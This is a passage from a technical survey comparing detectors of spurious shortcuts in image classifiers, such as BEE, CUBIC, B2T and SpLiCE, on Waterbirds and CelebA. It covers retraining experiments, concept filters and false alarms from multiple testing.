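With two classes this simplifies to $2500\,(n\cdot c)^2$, so the penalty pushes BEE's own score towards zero. BEE's score of 0.106 for "water" on the ordinary Waterbirds data gives a penalty of 28, and its score of 0.047 for "forest" gives 5.5. They averaged the penalties over all listed concepts, multiplied the result by 0.1 and added it to the usual training loss, which is 0.69 when guessing between two classes.

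| Training method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.2% ± 5.7 | 72.7% | 9.6% ± 1.0 | 58.2% |
| Extra weight on the worst group | 38.9% ± 5.4 | 71.2% | 8.1% ± 0.3 | 60.3% |
| Penalty on random concepts | 46.6% ± 2.7 | 75.3% | 9.4% ± 0.0 | 61.4% |
| Penalty on a language model's suggestions | 50.4% ± 0.1 | 76.6% | 8.3% ± 0.0 | 61.2% |
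| Penalty on BEE's concepts | 57.9% ± 0.3 | 79.8% | 10.4% ± 0.5 | 62.0% |

Giving extra weight to the worst group can't help here, because the training data no longer contain the rare groups. The most informative comparison is between BEE's concepts and random ones, which differ by 11.3 points on Waterbirds. This gap may understate the benefit of choosing the right concepts. The random ones came from the same filtered captions, which often mention forests and water, so some were probably real shortcuts.

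On CelebA the penalty made almost no difference to the worst group, likely because "man" scored no higher in BEE's list than irrelevant phrases such as "large". The penalty would then mostly penalise whatever these phrases have in common and have little effect on gender. The failure likely means that the list was wrong or that the text embeddings don't represent gender in the way the images do. It doesn't show that gender is harmless in this task, where gender predicts hair colour perfectly during training.

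Concept bottleneck models offer another way to retrain a model without a suspected concept, because their final classifier uses only units for named concepts. An auditor can delete the unit for "water", retrain the final classifier and measure its accuracy on waterbirds on land. But Păduraru and colleagues point out that restricting a model to named concepts lowered accuracy by up to 4.97% in earlier work, and that the units themselves can learn shortcuts. If most training pictures of webbed feet also showed water, the unit for "webbed feet" may respond to water too, and deleting the "water" unit would not remove the shortcut.

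Accuracy measured right after the deletion shows whether the existing classifier used the unit. If the final classifier is then retrained, it can move its weight to "boat" or "lake", so unchanged accuracy after retraining may only mean that the same cue was available through another unit.

Zaazou and Thomas retrained the image encoder itself, without naming any particular background. They pasted each cut-out object onto many random scenes and averaged the original encoder's embeddings of these pictures. Only the scene varies between pictures of the same object, so averaging over $K$ scenes reduces the variance due to the background by a factor of $K$. They then trained the encoder to produce this average for the object on any background. A linear probe on the new encoder exceeded 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, even though the probe's training data contained no counterexamples.

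Seeing thousands of birds on random backgrounds might improve an encoder regardless of the targets. To test this, Zaazou and Thomas trained a second encoder on the same pictures with the same amount of computation, but with ordinary classification into the correct classes. It did worse than the encoder trained on the averaged targets. The control is strong because the second encoder also had the advantage of seeing the labels. However, the training pictures combined birds from CUB with scenes from Places, the two collections used to build Waterbirds, so the test suits an encoder trained on them unusually well.

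Another of their experiments shows that an encoder can score well on Waterbirds-style images and still fail on real photographs. They replaced the averaged targets with two random vectors, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. Worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on artificial composites but dropped to 11.7% on real photographs. The encoder had learned to ignore the backgrounds, but had lost much of what it needed to recognise animals outside the composites.

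## How the methods compare and what they all miss

Researchers have compared some of these detectors directly, but their tests measure different things. One test counts how often a detector names a concept known to influence the classifier. Others measure whether a detector's concepts are useful for another purpose, such as writing better descriptions for zero-shot classification.

### Naming the most influential concept

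Méndez and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, using the probes they had trained on reduced versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. For each probe, they measured how much each labelled concept affected accuracy, and counted the concept that most favoured a class as the correct answer for that class. A detector succeeded at "top 3", for example, if its first three suggestions included this concept.

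| Test | Detector | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, candidates given | DrML | 27% | 49% | 67% |
| CelebA, candidates given | CUBIC | 31% | 58% | 73% |
| CelebA, no candidates | B2T | 4% | 9% | 14% |
| CelebA, no candidates | CUBIC | 21% | 32% | 37% |
| Waterbirds, no candidates | B2T | 33% | 54% | 63% |
| Waterbirds, no candidates | CUBIC | 29% | 58% | 71% |

B2T leads CUBIC on Waterbirds by one answer. The 12 datasets have two classes each, which makes 24 cases, and B2T was right in 8 of them and CUBIC in 7. With five guesses, CUBIC was right in 17 and B2T in 15. Only the CelebA results clearly separate the two methods.

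The comparison is slightly unfair to B2T because the method needs counterexamples and one sixth of the datasets have none. But if CUBIC did equally well at every strength of correlation, those datasets would explain only 3.5 points of the 17-point gap between the two methods on CelebA. B2T's captions may be a bigger problem. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) tried to recover labelled attributes from the captions of the captioning model BLIP-2. The average F1 score was 0.64 for everyday objects, 0.37 for the backgrounds in Waterbirds and 0.27 for the facial attributes in CelebA. If a captioning model rarely mentions a hat or a beard, B2T can't return it as a keyword.

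When the methods were given candidate attributes, there were presumably 19 for CelebA, since Méndez and colleagues used 20 attributes and one was the class. Random guessing would then include the correct attribute in its first one, three and five suggestions 5%, 16% and 26% of the time. DrML and CUBIC both do far better, but their first suggestion is usually wrong. Some of these mistakes may be minor, because several attributes can affect a probe almost equally and only one counts as correct.

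CUBIC is much better at comparing classifiers, on CelebA as well as Waterbirds. For a fixed concept on CelebA, its score and the measured effect ranked the probes almost identically (rank correlation above 0.95) in nearly 80% of cases.

This test didn't include BEE, but one variant of CUBIC scored concepts much as BEE does, by embedding the phrase alone instead of subtracting a plain description. It was right 18.2% of the time on CelebA without candidates, compared with 21.3% for the standard version. Taking the phrases from WordNet instead of image captions had a similar effect, lowering the result to 17.0%.

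### Better prompts and better detection

Păduraru and colleagues compared BEE with three other methods by adding each method's concepts to zero-shot descriptions, such as "a photo of a landbird in the forest". Each class gets one description per concept, and an image goes to the class with the best-matching description. One of the three other methods, Lg (Zhao, Kumano and Yamasaki, 2024), has a language model propose concepts based on image captions, then uses CLIP to score how specific each concept is to a class.

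| Concepts added | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 84.2% | 72.8% | 87.7% |
| B2T | 48.1% | 86.1% | 72.8% | 88.0% |
| SpLiCE | 48.1% | 82.5% | 67.2% | 90.2% |
| Lg | 46.1% | 85.9% | 50.6% | 87.2% |
| BEE | 50.3% | 86.3% | 73.1% | 85.7% |

BEE has the highest worst-group accuracy on both datasets, but this is weak evidence that it detects shortcuts best. The lists themselves show why. These are the examples that Păduraru and colleagues give for one class from each dataset:

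| Method | Waterbird | Dark hair |
|---|---|---|
| B2T | ocean, beach, surfer, boat, dock, water, lake | man, male |
| SpLiCE | flying | hairstyles, visor, amy, kate, fielder, cuff, rapper, cyclist |
| Lg | beach, lake, water, seagull, pond | man, sunglasses, young man, black hair, actor |
| BEE | swimming, water, lake, flying, boat, lifeguard, pond | hat, man, actor, person, dark, large, shirt |

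A list of concepts can score well on the prompt test while missing half the shortcut, or score very badly despite containing it. SpLiCE's examples for waterbirds include no words for water, perhaps because the weight on water was split among several words. Yet its concepts raised worst-group accuracy exactly as much as B2T's, which include several terms for water. On CelebA, Lg correctly lists "man", but its concepts lowered worst-group accuracy by 22 points, probably because it also lists "black hair", which produces descriptions like "a photo of a black hair with blonde hair".

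Small differences in the table mean little. If the worst group on Waterbirds is waterbirds on land, BEE's lead over B2T is 14 of 642 images. Using BEE's top 30 concepts instead of its usual cut-off changes the result by 4 points, almost twice that lead. On CelebA, BEE's gain is 0.3 points. That would be less than one photograph among the 180 blond men in the test set, but they cannot have been the worst group with BEE's prompts, because no whole number of correct answers out of 180 gives 73.1%.

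The prompt test also lacks a control with random phrases from the captions, so we don't know how much any mention of a background would help. The retraining experiment includes this control, and BEE's concepts beat both the random ones and Lg's on Waterbirds. The retraining experiment is the better comparison, although it doesn't include B2T or SpLiCE.

The lists contain different kinds of noise. "Amy" and "kate" probably come from SpLiCE's vocabulary of common caption words, since captions of celebrity photographs often include names. "Hairstyles" appears in SpLiCE's lists for both blond and dark hair, so it doesn't distinguish them. BEE's "large" and "person" are also uninformative. B2T has the cleanest list for dark hair even though it did poorly on CelebA overall, so one well-known example is evidently a poor guide to how a detector performs on thousands of others.

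Parent and colleagues also tested how well features from RaVL and the method of Jain and colleagues predict CLIP's top results. This test doesn't measure whether the features are spurious. For "jewelry", SPELUNKA's AUROC with 16 features was 0.93, while the older methods, including Domino, ranged from 0.69 to 0.80. With only two features, SPELUNKA had no advantage. Parent and colleagues had to adapt the older methods to a task they weren't designed for. For example, they gave RaVL the four quarters of each image instead of regions that follow the objects.

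### Shortcuts without a word

Most of these detectors return words, so they are likely to miss a cue that people can't see. *Invisible Shortcuts*, published in August 2026, shows how easily a network can learn one. Each ImageNet class was randomly assigned one of 22 combinations of JPEG compression settings. A chosen share of the training images received their class's combination, and the rest received a random one. A ResNet-50 was trained from scratch on each version of the data.

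As this share rose, the network's features revealed more about the compression settings, and also more about resizing and the make of the camera, which the experiment hadn't manipulated. Accuracy on the original test images fell when the correlation was strong, but it rose on test images compressed in the same way as the training images. An auditor who took the test set from the same source as the training data would therefore see accuracy rise.

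Such correlations also exist in ordinary datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between class and compression settings is 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger version, which has about 21,000 classes. These values are low, and in the controlled experiment a correlation of about 0.1 caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. However, networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to the traces. In LAION, the web collection, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time.

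An auditor can look for these shortcuts without any of the detectors. Counting how often each camera and compression setting appears in each class shows whether they correlate with the class, if the files still contain this information. Recompressing the test images at several levels shows whether the classifier's answers depend on compression. Networks trained only on Stable Diffusion images, all saved with the same settings, still encoded traces of image processing about as strongly as networks trained on photographs, so using generated images doesn't avoid the problem.

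The sensitivity can be reduced after training. *Invisible Shortcuts* describes a linear layer that transforms a trained encoder's embeddings so that a classifier can't easily predict the compression settings from them. The layer also reduced sensitivity to cameras, and ImageNet accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. If adding such a layer makes a classifier more accurate on pictures from a new camera, camera traces are a plausible cause of its earlier errors.

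### Concepts that the text encoder represents badly

A word is useful to a detector only if its embedding points in the direction that represents the concept in image embeddings. This is difficult in medicine because CLIP was trained on few X-rays with precise captions. Méndez and colleagues warn that CUBIC inherits this weakness and that its list of phrases would also need specialist terms.

Bertolini, Comte and colleagues (2025), in *Strengths and Limitations of Word-Based Task Explainability in Vision Language Models*, tested this on chest X-rays. For both CLIP and UniMedCLIP, which was trained on medical images, they trained a linear probe to recognise an enlarged heart and approximated its weight vector with a weighted sum of about 20 word embeddings. When they changed the brightness of one class, both models gave weight to a suitable word, such as "dark" or "bright". When they blurred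 one class, CLIP gave more weight to "blurred", but UniMedCLIP hardly responded.

Bertolini and colleagues then planted a correlation with sex by increasing the share of men among the patients with enlarged hearts by up to 25%. The weight of "male" should have risen, but it barely changed with either model, and "female" had the higher weight throughout. They conclude that images and text probably represent sex differently.

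This explanation is plausible, but Bertolini and colleagues don't report the probes' accuracy separately for men and women. The probes may never have learned the planted correlation, in which case the method's null result was correct. They also cite as evidence that nearly all the X-rays were more similar to "male" than to "female", but a constant offset between the two words, like the one the modality gap causes, would have the same effect. A better test is whether X-rays of men are more similar to "male" than X-rays of women are.

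In a specialist field, getting the direction from images is safer. An auditor with 50 labelled X-rays of men and 50 of women can subtract one average embedding from the other and compare the result with the probe's weights. The two sets should have the same mix of diagnoses, or the direction will partly represent the disease.

### Deciding which concepts belong to the class

A waterbird classifier should respond to "webbed feet" but not to "lake". Detectors need a filter to tell legitimate features like the first from shortcuts like the second. The filter can mistakenly remove a real shortcut, or it can leave in a legitimate feature, which the detector then reports as a shortcut.

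BEE's filter uses WordNet to remove words for categories broader or narrower than the class. For a bird classifier this would remove "crane", even if the cue is a harbour crane behind the gulls. On ImageNet the filter removes words related to any of the 1,000 classes, which include "seashore" and "lakeside", so it removes both words even though they name two of the most obvious backgrounds for birds. WordNet's categories don't include an object's parts, so "beak" would pass the filter and could count as a shortcut.

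Păduraru and colleagues say they saw no sign that the filter removed too much, because BEE kept finding new shortcuts. But a shortcut that the filter deletes never reaches BEE's list, so finding others doesn't show that none was lost. They also say that class-related concepts didn't get through the filter on a large scale, but at least one did, since "dark" is on BEE's list for dark hair.

CUBIC uses a language model to judge whether each concept is related to the class. This is risky for the most familiar shortcuts. For example, "lake" is related to "waterbird" in ordinary language.

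Choi and Lim avoid words at this step. They find concepts with a sparse autoencoder and mask the part of the image where each one is active. Let $P$ be CLIP's similarity between an image and the class name. They calculate

$$A=\frac12\left(\frac{P(\text{whole image})}{P(\text{image without the concept})}+\frac{P(\text{concept only})}{P(\text{whole image})}\right),$$

averaging each ratio over the images of the class. Concepts with unusually high values count as part of the class, and the rest count as context.

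This filter fails if CLIP itself relies on the background. About 75% of the leatherback turtles in ImageNet are on beaches. Suppose CLIP's similarity to "leatherback turtle" is 0.30 for a whole picture, 0.24 without the beach and 0.18 for the beach alone. Then $A=0.93$. If the similarity is 0.30 without an irrelevant cloud and 0.15 for the cloud alone, $A=0.75$. With a threshold of 0.9, the filter treats the beach as part of the turtle, so the detector never reports the beach.

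None of these filters can be fully reliable, because whether a concept is legitimate depends on the task. A practical precaution is to score all the concepts before filtering, so that the auditor can read the highest-scoring concepts that the filter removed, say the top 50 for each class.

### Testing thousands of concepts

Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 concepts that the classifier doesn't use, at a significance threshold of 1%. The expected number of false alarms is $10{,}000\times0.01=100$. If the auditor also tests ten real shortcuts and detects them all, the list of flagged concepts has about 110 entries, and about 91% of them are false alarms.

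Overlap between concepts doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, but it makes them come in groups. If "water" passes by chance, "lake" and "pond" probably will too, so several related words on a list are not independent confirmation.

The strictest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 10,000 tests, a threshold of 0.01 becomes one in a million, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 1%. Detecting a real effect equally reliably then takes nearly three times as many images. A less demanding remedy is to repeat the test on new images for only the 100 or so flagged concepts. At the same threshold, only about one false alarm should remain. This check is even more important for SPELUNKA, because its 95% intervals correspond to a threshold of 5% for each entity. Its minimum shift of 5 points does remove some false alarms.

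Rankings have the same problem, even though they involve no formal test. CUBIC searches about 160,000 phrases. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.044, and the largest of 160,000 such cosines would be about 0.20. CUBIC's top concepts for Waterbirds include "presidential yacht" at 0.164 and "yellow forest" at −0.190, so scores of this size could arise by chance. Real phrases aren't spread evenly over the space, so 0.20 is only a rough guide. The top phrases describe water and forests, which phrases ranked by chance wouldn't, and this is better evidence than the scores that the findings are real.

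To measure how high a concept can score by chance, an auditor can shuffle the class labels, train a new probe and record its highest score, then repeat this 100 times. Each of CUBIC's probes takes less than 20 seconds to train, so this takes about half an hour. A concept is worth investigating if its score exceeds at least 95 of the 100 recorded scores. This test accounts for the number of phrases and the overlap between them, but it can't correct for a text embedding of "water" that also encodes a waterbird's body.

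Some detectors flag concepts in every dataset, even one with no spurious correlations. Choi and Lim flag every context concept whose average activation in a class is more than one standard deviation above the mean for context concepts. If the activations followed a bell curve, the rule would flag about 16% of them in any dataset. The rule also compares concepts only within a class, so it can flag one that is equally common in every class.

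*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to list the attributes in each training image, then selects exactly one attribute per class, the one with the highest *mutual information*, which measures how much an attribute reduces uncertainty about the class. This prevents false alarms from very rare attributes. In a set of 500 waterbird and 500 landbird pictures, "snow" has a mutual information of 0.001 bits if it appears in a single waterbird picture, while "water" has 0.53 bits if it appears in 450 waterbird pictures and 50 landbird pictures. But a photographer's signature on ten waterbird pictures has only 0.01 bits, so the method would overlook this shortcut too.

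Testing a detector on classifiers without a shortcut shows how often it raises false alarms. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) includes such a control for a method that scores concept directions without using labels for the shortcut. On a dataset of coloured digits, no concept in the unbiased models scored above 0.7. However, the method's threshold is 0.55, so any concept that scored between 0.55 and 0.7 would still be a false alarm.

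### Requirements, results and failures

The table covers the main detectors. Those that return words also share the weaknesses described above.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpLiCE | Images with class labels, a word list | Weighted words for each class | Synonyms share the weight, or the classifier ignores a common concept |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many images | Directions to name afterwards | Units change between training runs, or nobody recognises what they represent |
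| ConceptScope | Images with class labels, a trained autoencoder | Concepts sorted into class features, context and bias | CLIP itself relies on the background |
| DrML | A linear probe, a list of attributes | The influence of each attribute on each class | The shortcut isn't on the list |
| BEE | A linear probe, captions of the training images, a class filter | Ranked phrases for each class | The captions omit the cue, the filter deletes it, or all phrases share an offset |
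| CUBIC | A linear probe for two classes, a noun that covers both, a class filter | Ranked phrases and the class each one favours | The text encoder misrepresents the concept or ties it to a class |
| Domino | Labelled images that include errors, a list of phrases | Groups of images with a description | There are no counterexamples |
| Jain and colleagues | Labelled images that include errors, a list of captions | One direction per class, with captions | There are no counterexamples, or a class has several problems |
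| B2T | Labelled images that include errors, a captioning model | Keywords for the errors in each class | There are no counterexamples, or the captions omit the cue |
| RaVL | Labelled images that include errors, divided into regions | Ranked groups of image regions | There are no counterexamples, or the cue isn't confined to a region |
| SPELUNKA | Images that fit a query, a captioning model | Phrases that are more or less common in the top results | Every image contains the cue, or captions are more accurate for the top results |
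| VisDiff | Two sets of images, a captioning model | Sentences that describe the difference | The difference is rare, or only the pairing of concepts changes |
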